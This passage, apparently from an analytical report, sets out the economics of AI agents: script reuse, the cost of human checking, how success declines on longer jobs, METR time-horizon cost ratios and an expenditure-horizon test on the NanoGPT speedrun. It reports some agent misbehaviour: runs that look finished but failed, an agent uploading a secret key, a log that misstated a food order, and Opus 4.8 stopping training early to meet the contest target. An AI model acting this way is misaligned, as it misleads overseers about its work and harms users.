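The formula also leaves out reliability, and scripts can be more reliable than the agents they replace. The GLM script succeeded on all 30 new calendar events, while the agent succeeded on 14. Together, six phone scripts completed 178 of 180 jobs, while the agents completed 157.

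### Deciding before the future is known

A company rarely knows how often a job will recur. Ming and colleagues designed a system called PACE that uses past requests to decide when a script is worth proposing. It assumes that a job will recur at most about as many times as it already has, and fewer if interface changes are likely to break the script sooner. It proposes a script only if the expected savings exceed the expected cost, including failed attempts. The calendar script takes 19 uses to pay for itself, so the agent would handle roughly the first 19 events.

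PACE also limits its total spending, and in the main tests the limit was 125% of the cost of always using the agent. The limit holds even if every forecast is wrong, provided the maximum cost of each action is known.

The researchers simulated PACE on four real sequences of events, including hospital records and Wikipedia edits, with each type of event standing in for a computer job. PACE cost 17.3% less on average than always using the agent. It saved 22% to 42% on Wikipedia edits by software tools but only 4% to 6% on edits by people, and it cost up to 3% more on the hospital records. A version that kept trying to make scripts without checking expected savings or the spending limit cost three to five times as much as PACE.

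These results come from simulations that use measured costs, and they depend on how those costs are assigned to jobs. When the most frequent jobs had the most expensive and least reliable scripts, PACE cost about 1.5% more than always using the agent.

### Learning the program instead of the procedure

A script written for one task, such as adding calendar events, can't do another, such as cancelling them. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) spreads the set-up cost over more tasks by having an agent explore a whole website in advance. The agent records the types of page, the operations available on each and the page each operation leads to. For a new task, a model uses this map to write a complete program, which normally runs without further planning by the model. If a button has moved, an ordinary agent takes over for that step and corrects the map.

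To count one user's unpopular comments, for example, the model can combine operations for opening a forum, sorting posts and reading votes, even if nobody has asked for that count before. ActionEngine completed 91.2% of 655 tasks across four types of website, compared with 82.7% for the best agent that chose each step as it went. Each task cost an eighth as much, and the savings covered the cost of exploring a site after 39 to 101 tasks.

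That is a longer payback than most of the scripts have, but any task on the site counts towards it. If a company runs 20 different jobs on one website, six times each, a script with an 11-use payback would lose money on every job. A shared map would serve all 120 uses and could pay for itself. A map works less well when the right next step depends on unpredictable search results, because the model can't plan the whole program before the results appear.

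Reuse saves little when the agent's work is already cheap. Mak and colleagues encouraged agents with a command line to save their own tools for later tasks. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 made 21 tools and reused 12 of them, but the average cost fell only from 37 cents to 35. On APEX-Agents it rose from 48 cents to 50. Scores did not detectably improve either. Writing a few lines of code again costs very little, so s in the payback formula is close to zero.

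### The work that remains for agents

At the prices in the calendar example, adding 1,000 events would cost about $314 with an agent and about $4 with a script, including the cost of making the script. A company that expects to repeat a job that often should compare the agent with a script as well as with an employee. Even an agent that is far cheaper than an employee may be worth buying only for the few runs it takes to learn the procedure.

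Agents are then left with the jobs that differ each time, the exceptions a script can't handle, and the repairs when an interface changes. Suppose a company has 1,000 calendar events, which an agent completes 95% of the time at 31 cents each, and 100 varied office jobs, which it completes 27% of the time at $7.80 each. Moving the calendar events to a script removes 91% of the agent's jobs but only 28% of the company's spending. The average cost of an agent run rises from about $1 to $7.80, and the completion rate falls from 89% to 27%, even though the model is the same.

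## Adding the cost of failures and human checking

The cost per completed task leaves out the cost of having a person check whether the result is good enough to use. Failed runs often look finished, like the vaccine booking for "Jennifer" that ended on an ordinary confirmation page. A company therefore has to check failed runs as well as successful ones, and this can cost more than the computation.

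### The cost per accepted result

Suppose a run costs c, checking its output costs h, and the run succeeds with probability p. A person checks every output. If it is right, the company uses it, and if it is wrong, the company discards it and starts another run. It takes 1/p runs on average to get a good result, and each one costs c + h, so the cost per accepted result is

(c + h) / p

This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, that the checker is always right, and that a failure costs nothing beyond the wasted run and check.

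Suppose an agent's run costs $5, checking it costs $15, and it has a 50% chance of success on a job that a person would do for $60. An accepted result takes two runs and two checks on average, so it costs $40. The agent breaks even at a success rate of (c + h)/W, where c is the cost of a run, h is the cost of a check and W is what the person would charge. In this example, that rate is 20/60, or one third.

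Suppose that doubling the computation to $10 raises the chance of success to 70%. The cost per completed task, which ignores checking, rises from $10 to $14.29. But the cost per accepted result falls from $40 to $35.71, because the checker reviews fewer bad outputs for each one accepted. Checking costs drop by $8.57 per accepted result, twice the increase in computing costs. The extra computation would lower the cost per accepted result at any success rate above 62.5%.

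Automated reviewers can have the same effect. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model criticised an agent's work on Terminal-Bench and the agent then revised it. One round of criticism gave 62.7% accuracy at 47 cents per trial, and two rounds gave 65.6% at 61 cents. The second round raised the computing cost per success from 75 cents to 93. But if human checking cost $15 per output, the second round would lower the total cost per accepted result from $24.67 to $23.80.

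Sometimes the more expensive run is cheaper even without a human check. *Vero* (2026) had agents write software together with mathematical proofs that it works, which a computer can check. GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting had the highest total bill, but it cost $106 per completed project, compared with $182 to $464 for the other configurations. Unfinished runs cost more than finished ones, so c has to be the average over all runs. A company that budgets from its successful runs will set c too low. (The researchers had to estimate the cost of about two-thirds of the runs, because those runs hit a time limit before reporting their usage.)

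### When to stop retrying

As with GPT-5, attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

A company can limit the waste by giving the job to a person after a fixed number of failures. With one attempt, the expected cost is

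c + h + (1 − p)W

or $50 in the example. With independent attempts, a second try would lower it to $45. But suppose the agent always succeeds at half of the jobs and always fails at the other half. A second try then adds $20 to every failed job and rescues none of them, which raises the average cost to $60 and wipes out the saving.

A failed run may still leave a useful draft. If the person can finish the job from that draft in half the usual time, one attempt followed by a repair costs $35 on average, which is less than retrying until a run succeeds, even when attempts are independent.

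### What checking costs in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how long experts took to assess model outputs in OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361. Assessing a model's output took 109 minutes and cost $86, while producing it with GPT-5 cost less than a dollar.

| Model | Success rate | Run only | One try, then a person | Retry until accepted |
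|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

*The expert's cost divided by the cost with the model. Below 1, using the model costs more. Success means that experts preferred the model's work to the professional's.*

GPT-5 looks 474 times cheaper than the expert when its work goes unchecked, but at most 1.63 times cheaper once the cost of human checking is included. A model must succeed on about 24% of tasks to break even. GPT-4o falls short of that, so using it loses money even though its computation is almost free. Cheaper tokens would barely change these results. Unless checking became faster, even a model that always succeeded would cost about $87 per task, a quarter of the expert's price.

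The success rate depends on how good the work has to be. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the rest were for usable work that was weaker than the professional's. If a company accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic work, the success rate would be about 82%, and the cost per accepted result would fall from about $222 to $105. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human professional's work, which makes the professional look cheaper than they are.

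McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and tokens 20% to 25%. The consultancy's estimate covers one kind of agent and excludes fixed costs such as maintenance staff. On these figures, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by 10% to 13%, while halving the time spent on oversight would cut them by more than a third. McKinsey expects experts to review only 10% to 20% of runs when banks use agents to sign up new customers. Reviewing a sample is cheaper, but reviewers will miss any errors in the other runs.

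Checking also limits how much work a company can get from its agents. If each check takes 15 minutes, one reviewer can assess 32 outputs in an eight-hour day. That yields 16 accepted results at a 50% success rate and about 22 at 70%, however many agents the company runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that properly reviewing a code change takes far more effort than clicking "approve", which gives busy reviewers a reason to approve changes without a proper review. In interviews with 17 developers, summarised in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), oversight mostly consisted of spot checks and rules of thumb.

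### Errors that checkers miss

People miss many errors even when they know they are being tested. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge finished runs by a computer-use agent. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, so guessing would have scored 50%. With the standard record of the agent's steps and screenshots, participants judged 73% of the answers correctly and took nearly four minutes per answer.

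The researchers then tried an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 77%, which was not a meaningful improvement in such a small study. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. In an earlier part of the project, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant believed a log that listed three items in an online food order when the basket held only two.

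*HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that shows the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people checked eight answers each and could correct any they thought were wrong. They took 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the tool and 168 seconds without it. When the agent was wrong, they submitted a wrong answer in 32% of cases with the tool and 39% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Faster checking lowers h, but neither experiment gives good evidence that it helps people catch more errors.

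Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive what happens when the checker is imperfect. If m is the chance of accepting a wrong output and r the chance of rejecting a right one, the share of outputs that the checker accepts is

A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)m

The cost per accepted result is then (c + h)/A, and the share of accepted results that are wrong is (1 − p)m/A.

In the $60 example, suppose the checker accepts 40% of wrong outputs and never rejects a right one. The company accepts 70% of outputs instead of 50%, and the cost per accepted result falls from $40 to $28.57, but 29% of the accepted results are wrong. If each of these errors costs more than $110 to fix, it would have been cheaper to pay a careful person $60.

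At these prices, adding a second check is never the cheapest option. If another reviewer, equally good and fully independent, looks at everything that passes the first check, errors fall to 14% of accepted results and the cost rises to $52.59. A single check is cheaper when each error costs less than $110, and using the person instead of the agent is cheaper when errors cost more. The real benefit of a second check would also be smaller, because two reviewers who both trust a reasonable-looking process will miss many of the same errors.

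Automated checks are much cheaper, but they can fail in a similar way. *VeriHarness* (2026) picks the best of several attempts for $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. But when every attempt contained the same error, the checker sometimes accepted it.

### Failures that do damage

Some failures cost money even if the checker catches them. An agent that uploads a secret key, as one did in OSWorld 2.0, has done the damage before anyone reviews its work. If d is the average damage per run, the cost per accepted result becomes (c + h + d)/p. In the original example, if one run in a hundred does $1,000 of damage, d is $10. The cost per accepted result then rises from $40 to $60, so the agent no longer saves anything.

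Other damage happens only when someone uses a bad result. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs on GDPval, or nearly 2% of all its outputs, as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If reviewers missed 40% of these and each missed one cost $10,000, the expected loss would be about $73 per output, almost as much as the review costs. Patwardhan and colleagues leave this loss out of their comparison.

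### Work that takes as long to check as to do

If checking a result takes as long as doing the job, the cost of the check (h) is at least the cost of having a person do the job (W), and the agent isn't worth using at any success rate. In the *HANSEL* experiment, people without the tool sometimes ignored the agent's answer and did the task themselves. A company that has to do this for every result pays for the agent as well as for a person to do the whole job.

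The ratio of checking time to working time therefore matters as much as the agent's ability. A programmer can run a test suite in minutes on code that took a day to write. A financial forecast may take almost as long to check as to make, because the reviewer has to find the same figures and question the same assumptions.

### How failure grows with the length of the job

The formula treats p as fixed, but agents succeed less often at longer jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple rule for how quickly success falls. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the job, measured by the time a person would need. The chance of finishing a job of length T is then

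P(T) = 2^(−T/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which Ord also calls its half-life. An agent with a half-life of five hours finishes half of all five-hour jobs, a quarter of ten-hour jobs and an eighth of 15-hour jobs. Doubling the length of a job squares the chance of success. High reliability is possible only on very short jobs, because the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the half-life, or four minutes for this agent.

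This pattern would arise if a job were a long series of small steps and failing any one of them meant failing the whole job. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, while using one adjustable number instead of two.

A person's pay grows in proportion to the length of the job. The agent's cost grows much faster, because a longer job makes each attempt more expensive and, under Ord's rule, also requires more attempts. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) combines the rule with a price of 22 cents per step, 80 steps for each hour of human work, a half-life of five hours and a human cost of $150 an hour. An eight-hour job then costs $597 with the agent and $1,200 with a person, while a 16-hour job costs $3,286 with the agent and $2,400 with a person. A 40-hour job takes the agent 256 attempts on average and costs about $243,000, compared with $6,000 for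 a person.

Stakenborg's $597 covers about three attempts but includes only about $90 for oversight. If a person spent 15% of the job's length checking each attempt, the total would be about $1,050, and most of the saving would disappear.

If an agent costs a dollars and its checking b dollars per hour of human work, and a person earns w dollars an hour, the longest job worth giving to the agent is

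T = T₅₀ × log₂(w / (a + b))

With Stakenborg's prices and the 15% check, this limit is about 1.8 half-lives, or nine hours for an agent with a half-life of five hours. Halving the price of computation would extend the limit to about 11 hours, while doubling the half-life would extend it to 18. Stakenborg concludes that reliability matters far more than price. A five-hour half-life was realistic in early 2026, but newer models can do much longer jobs. AISI measured an 80% horizon of about 14 hours, which would correspond to a half-life of about 43 hours under Ord's rule.

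### A gentler curve

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts that an agent's chance of failing probably falls as it gets further into a job. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out, allows for this with one extra number, k:

P(T) = 2^(−(T/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original rule. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls over time. In METR's data, k is about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For the same half-life, a lower k means more success on long jobs and less on short ones.

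| Length of job | Person | Success, constant rate | Agent's cost, constant rate | Success, Weibull | Agent's cost, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | 87% | $46 | 77% | $52 |
| 4 hours | $600 | 57% | $292 | 55% | $307 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | 33% | $1,053 | 40% | $870 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | 11% | $6,543 | 25% | $2,867 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | 0.4% | $474,000 | 9% | $20,700 |

*Illustrative costs per accepted result with a five-hour half-life, k = 0.6, Stakenborg's cost per attempt and a check of every attempt that takes 15% of the job's length.*

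Under the Weibull curve, the 40-hour job is about 23 times cheaper, but it still costs more than three times as much as the person. The choice of curve matters much less for jobs of up to eight hours. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes another explanation that fits about as well. It treats a job's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures a player's strength. In the simplest version of this explanation, a 40-hour job would take nine attempts on average.

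We can't tell from the data which curve is right at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. The length of job an agent can handle at that reliability is therefore uncertain by a factor of 20.

Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* raises the more basic objection that a mixture of easy and hard jobs would produce the gentler curve even without a falling failure rate. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the jobs and two hours on the other half. It then finishes 25% of 20-hour jobs and 12.5% of 40-hour jobs. Under Ord's original rule, doubling the length would have cut 25% to about 6%, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, even though its failure rate is constant throughout each job.

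The average success rate also gives a poor estimate of the cost of retries. In this mixture, the easier 40-hour jobs take four attempts on average and the harder ones take about a million, whereas every job would take eight on average if each had a 12.5% success rate.

### Repairing errors along the way

Ord's original explanation assumes that one failed part ruins the job, but an agent that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. An agent that repairs half of its otherwise fatal errors doubles its half-life, and one that repairs 90% increases it tenfold. The curve keeps the same shape if the agent is equally good at repairs throughout the job, but it flattens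 if the agent gets better at them as it learns about the job.

The same steps can also be harder when they are part of a longer job. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573 of 800. When Zhao gave it the second half as a new task, starting from the correct midpoint, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

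This suggests checking the work at intervals and redoing only the part that failed. Suppose a job has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a check costs as much as v steps. If the company checks every k steps and redoes any segment that fails, the expected cost, measured in steps, is

(n/k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

The task has n/k segments. Each attempt at a segment costs k + v, and a segment needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. For a fixed k, the total cost is proportional to n, which avoids the explosive growth in Stakenborg's model. When errors are rare and checks are cheap, the best interval k is roughly √(v/ε), so a check that costs four times as much should happen about half as often.

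Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step calculations, in which about 5% of steps went wrong. When a check counted as one step of computation, checking every four steps took about 24 steps' worth of computation in total, compared with about 35 for a single check at the end. When a check counted as 16 steps, the single check at the end took the least computation of the options they tried. The formula had predicted the best interval in each case. The program that did these checks never made a mistake, but a person who misses a third of errors would let those errors through to the next segment.

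People who check an agent's work also have to choose how often to do it. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people who had checked only at the end typically had to review the agent's history from the beginning to find out what went wrong. But watching every action takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour job into four to eight parts would cut the agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times. The remaining gap comes partly from the time people spend describing each part and passing on what the agent has learned. Some work also can't be checked partway through. For example, the design of a large software system may look sound for weeks until later work shows that it was wrong.

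## Comparing an agent with a paid worker

The best agents can do much longer jobs than they could a year ago, and the cost per job has grown too. Whether that makes them a worse bargain depends on what a person would charge for the same work. The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it. If an engineer costs $120 an hour and an agent does a two-hour job for $12, the ratio is 5%. If next year's agent needs $1,200 for a 20-hour job, the ratio is 50%, and the cost of checking its work could easily use up the remaining saving.

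### How long a job agents can manage

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, could complete half of those that take about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of the tasks that take 24 hours. By March, she thought that guess was much too low.

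The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests contain few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and the human times for those tasks are often guesses. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, along with an early result for Claude Mythos Preview.

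We can have more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would also change the cost ratio, because the human cost of a task is the time a person takes multiplied by a wage.

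*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these add more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

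A time horizon doesn't include a price. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets agents keep spending until their performance levels off, and sometimes long after that. The total cost of a test is therefore a poor guide to the minimum cost of achieving the same performance.

### Ord's hourly rate

In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, found a way to extract a price from one of METR's charts. The chart, which METR published with its GPT-5 results, shows how far each model's time horizon rises as the spending allowed per task goes up. Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as

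H = C / T

where C is the spending per task and T is the 50% time horizon at that level of spending. The hours in T are hours of human work, so H can be compared directly with a wage.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log T = log C − log H, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with slope 1. Lines for lower hourly costs lie further left. Human work roughly follows one of these lines, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. An agent's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

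Ord slid a constant-cost line across the chart until it just touched each agent's curve. The line touches the curve at the agent's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest. There, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. Past that point, the horizon grows more slowly than spending, so the hourly cost rises. Ord also marked a saturation point, where it takes 10% more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1%. He concedes that the 10% figure is arbitrary, but the saturation point falls roughly where the curves look flat.

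| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its limit | $350 |
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

*Ord's estimates from METR's chart.*

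Multiplying the rates by the task lengths shows that returns diminish quickly. GPT-5 needs about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, which is nearly 25 times the money for less than three times the length. At its limit of 90 minutes, o3 needs $525 per task. An engineer would cost $180 for the same task and would be much more likely to finish it.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. If that pattern continued, new models would reach a given horizon some time before they were affordable for tasks of that length, and companies' use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

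Ord calls this evidence moderate and has doubts about the prices behind it. METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, an older and more expensive one. He suspects the true costs could be several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. The sample is also small, and some models don't submit an answer until their budget has almost run out, so it is hard to see where their curves flatten.

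### What successful runs cost

In 2026 a critic of Ord's analysis used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took the tasks the model had completed that were close in length to its 50% horizon, estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens, and divided it by the cost of paying a human to do the task. The median ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it had not trended upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, a 3% ratio means the agent costs $3.60 for work that would take the engineer an hour.

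Even if the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's pay stays flat, Ord is right that the cost of reaching each new horizon rises exponentially. The dispute is about whether it rises faster than the person's pay.

The critic also asked how much progress would remain if companies refused to pay more than a small fraction of the human cost. A task now counts only if the agent completes it and stays within the limit, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

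P(pass) × P(within the limit, if it passes)

and the "affordable" horizon is the longest t for which this product is at least 50%. For a four-hour task at $120 an hour, a limit of one thirty-second of the human cost allows $15 per task. The strictest limits ruled out some models, but enough recent ones passed to keep up the pace. Since 2024, the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit is a quarter of the human cost, a thirty-second of it, or nothing at all.

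### Why the two rates differ

GPT-5's costs illustrate where the gap comes from. In METR's records, its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

That budget is a ceiling, so a task that GPT-5 can finish for $1.29 costs $1.29 whether the ceiling is $10 or $100. Raising the ceiling helps with harder tasks, many of which are much longer. Because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, a few more successes on very long tasks move the whole curve, including its halfway point. Once the ceiling passes $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon comes from tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Ord's method then divides the price of finishing a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

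A hypothetical agent does 90-minute tasks for $1.50 and four-hour tasks for $16, so its true hourly costs are $1 and $4. If it needs a $16 ceiling to reach a 1.6-hour horizon, Ord's method divides $16 by 1.6 and gives $10 an hour, which is more than the agent costs at either length.

The critic compared a simplified version of Ord's calculation with the median cost of successful tasks near each horizon. The simplified calculation was between nine and 64 times too high, depending on the model. Errors that large and uneven could create the appearance of a rising trend across a handful of models when there is none. The objection is weaker against Ord's broader point about diminishing returns, because it does take much more money to get GPT-5 to finish the longest tasks it can manage.

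### How far to trust the 3%

The critic's median includes only successful runs, but a company also pays for the failures. Suppose GPT-5 attempts 90-minute tasks with a $10 ceiling per run. Half of its runs succeed at $1.29 each, and the other half fail after using the full $10. The average run costs $5.65, so each completed task costs $11.29, almost nine times as much as a successful run. That is about $7.50 an hour, which is close to the figure Ord's method would give but still only 6% of what the engineer would charge.

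Many failed runs stop well before the ceiling because the agent treats the task as finished. When the critic included failures, the median ratio barely changed for most models, though it rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. But a few very expensive runs can raise the average cost, which determines a company's bill, without changing the median much.

Successful runs are also a favourable sample of the work. Among them, the cost ratio falls as tasks get longer, which the critic attributes to selection. Agents complete few of the longest tasks, and probably the ones that are cheap for them. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of what it would cost a company to get the other long tasks done.

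Both parts of the ratio are estimates. For the agent's cost, the critic multiplied each run's tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This assumes that agents use equal numbers of input and output tokens. For one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the OpenRouter prices were twice Anthropic's own. The method's results roughly matched the few exact costs that METR had recorded. For the human cost, METR timed people who were new to each project. If an employee who knows the code needs a third of the time, a 3% ratio becomes 9%.

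The early part of the trend is also a poor guide to the ratio of agent cost to human cost at 50 or 100 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task gets steadily harder for an agent as the human time grows. Difficulty for agents hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, though it does rise with length for longer tasks. A person costs 15 times as much for a 30-minute task as for a two-minute one, so the small rise in difficulty over this range would tend to hold the cost ratio down.

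None of these corrections matters as much as checking. Dividing the cost per accepted result by the human cost gives

(r + v) / p

where r is the average inference cost of a run and v is the cost of a check, both as fractions of the human cost, and p is the chance of success. In GDPval, v was about 24%. A software task with good automatic tests might need only a brief look from a person, perhaps 5% of the human cost.

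| Inference cost of a run | Total with 5% checking | Total with 24% checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | 54% |
| 6% | 22% | 60% |
| 26% | 62% | 100% |

*Illustrative cost per accepted result as a share of the human cost, at a 50% success rate.*

With checking at 24% of the human cost, doubling the inference cost from 3% to 6% raises the total only from 54% to 60%. Inference would have to become almost nine times as expensive, relative to people, before the agent lost its advantage. Ord's question is important, but for tasks near the horizon, only a very large increase in relative inference cost would change a buyer's decision.

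A lower success rate does more harm. If it fell to 20%, the total would be 135% of the human cost, even with inference still at 3%. That could happen when a company moves from benchmark tasks to its own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR hasn't measured these models directly, so the extrapolations rely on a general index of model ability and the exact multiples deserve little weight. But the companies' own data suggest that agents are much less reliable on messy work than a benchmark horizon implies.

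### Work with no pass mark

The cost ratio works for tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. Other jobs, such as making a program faster, have no natural end, so the manager has to decide how much to spend on an agent before paying a person instead.

For this kind of work, METR proposed a measure in 2026 called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on the same problem. If A(x) is the improvement an agent makes for x dollars and B(x) is what people make for the same money, the expenditure horizon E satisfies

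A(E) = B(E)

At budgets below E, the agent achieves more than the person for the same money, and above E the person achieves more. This assumes that the agent starts out ahead and runs out of useful ideas sooner, as agents did in earlier METR tests. If an agent stayed ahead at every budget, the curves would never cross and the measure would not apply.

METR tried this comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest resembles real AI research in some ways, and one method invented for it, the Muon optimizer, is now widely used.

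To estimate the cost of progress made by people, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants, who estimated that six of their records took 142 hours of work. Those records gave a total speed-up of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every recent record, then scaled up the results because they were lower than the contestants' estimates, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The hours needed per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

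METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a training-time record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. The agents could run experiments on 32 chips at once. Small differences in training time are partly due to chance, so METR timed the promising versions again after each run.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the second round of timing. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of about $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of about $2,300. At METR's rate, people would have achieved a gain of about 4% for $10,000.

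### What the agents found

METR asked the maintainer of the speedrun, who decides which changes to accept, to review the agents' ideas. The maintainer would accept about 70% of them, but some of the largest gains came from the rejected ones. The accepted ideas account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. At the human rate, those gains are worth roughly $2,250 and $1,250, while the runs cost up to $10,000 each.

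In one accepted change, GPT-5.5 found from its timing records that loading the data was slow and rewrote that part of the program. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. In another, Opus 4.8 improved how the training time was divided between stages, which saved about 60 steps. But the agents spent most of their effort adjusting settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The maintainer described this work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than the more general changes people tend to make.

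The rejected changes tended to be too specific to the contest's target. Opus 4.8, for example, kept training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the model reached the target. That saves time in the contest but doesn't improve how models are trained.

### Sensitivity to the human rate

The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the estimate of what people charge for progress.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
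|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

*Expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun under three assumptions, before removing changes the maintainer would reject.*

Cutting the human rate from $2,500 to $1,000 reduces Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts it behind GPT-5.5. The true rate may well be higher than $2,500. One contestant reported another 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year, which METR left out because they didn't belong to any single record. Spread over that contestant's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contestants reported.

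The comparison also includes the cost of the agents' experiments but leaves out what people spent on chips. Leaving out the human spending makes little difference, because each of the two contestants spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. For most agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, and METR thinks its harness used the chips inefficiently. Cheaper experiments would let an agent reach its gains sooner but wouldn't move the expenditure horizon much, because the agent's curve is almost flat by that point.

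Starting from the March record puts the agents at a disadvantage, since it already contained some improvements made by AI. Starting from an older record gives them an advantage. In an earlier trial that started from a late 2024 version, Opus 4.7 recalled improvements that people had made since then and simply applied them.

### When to switch to a person

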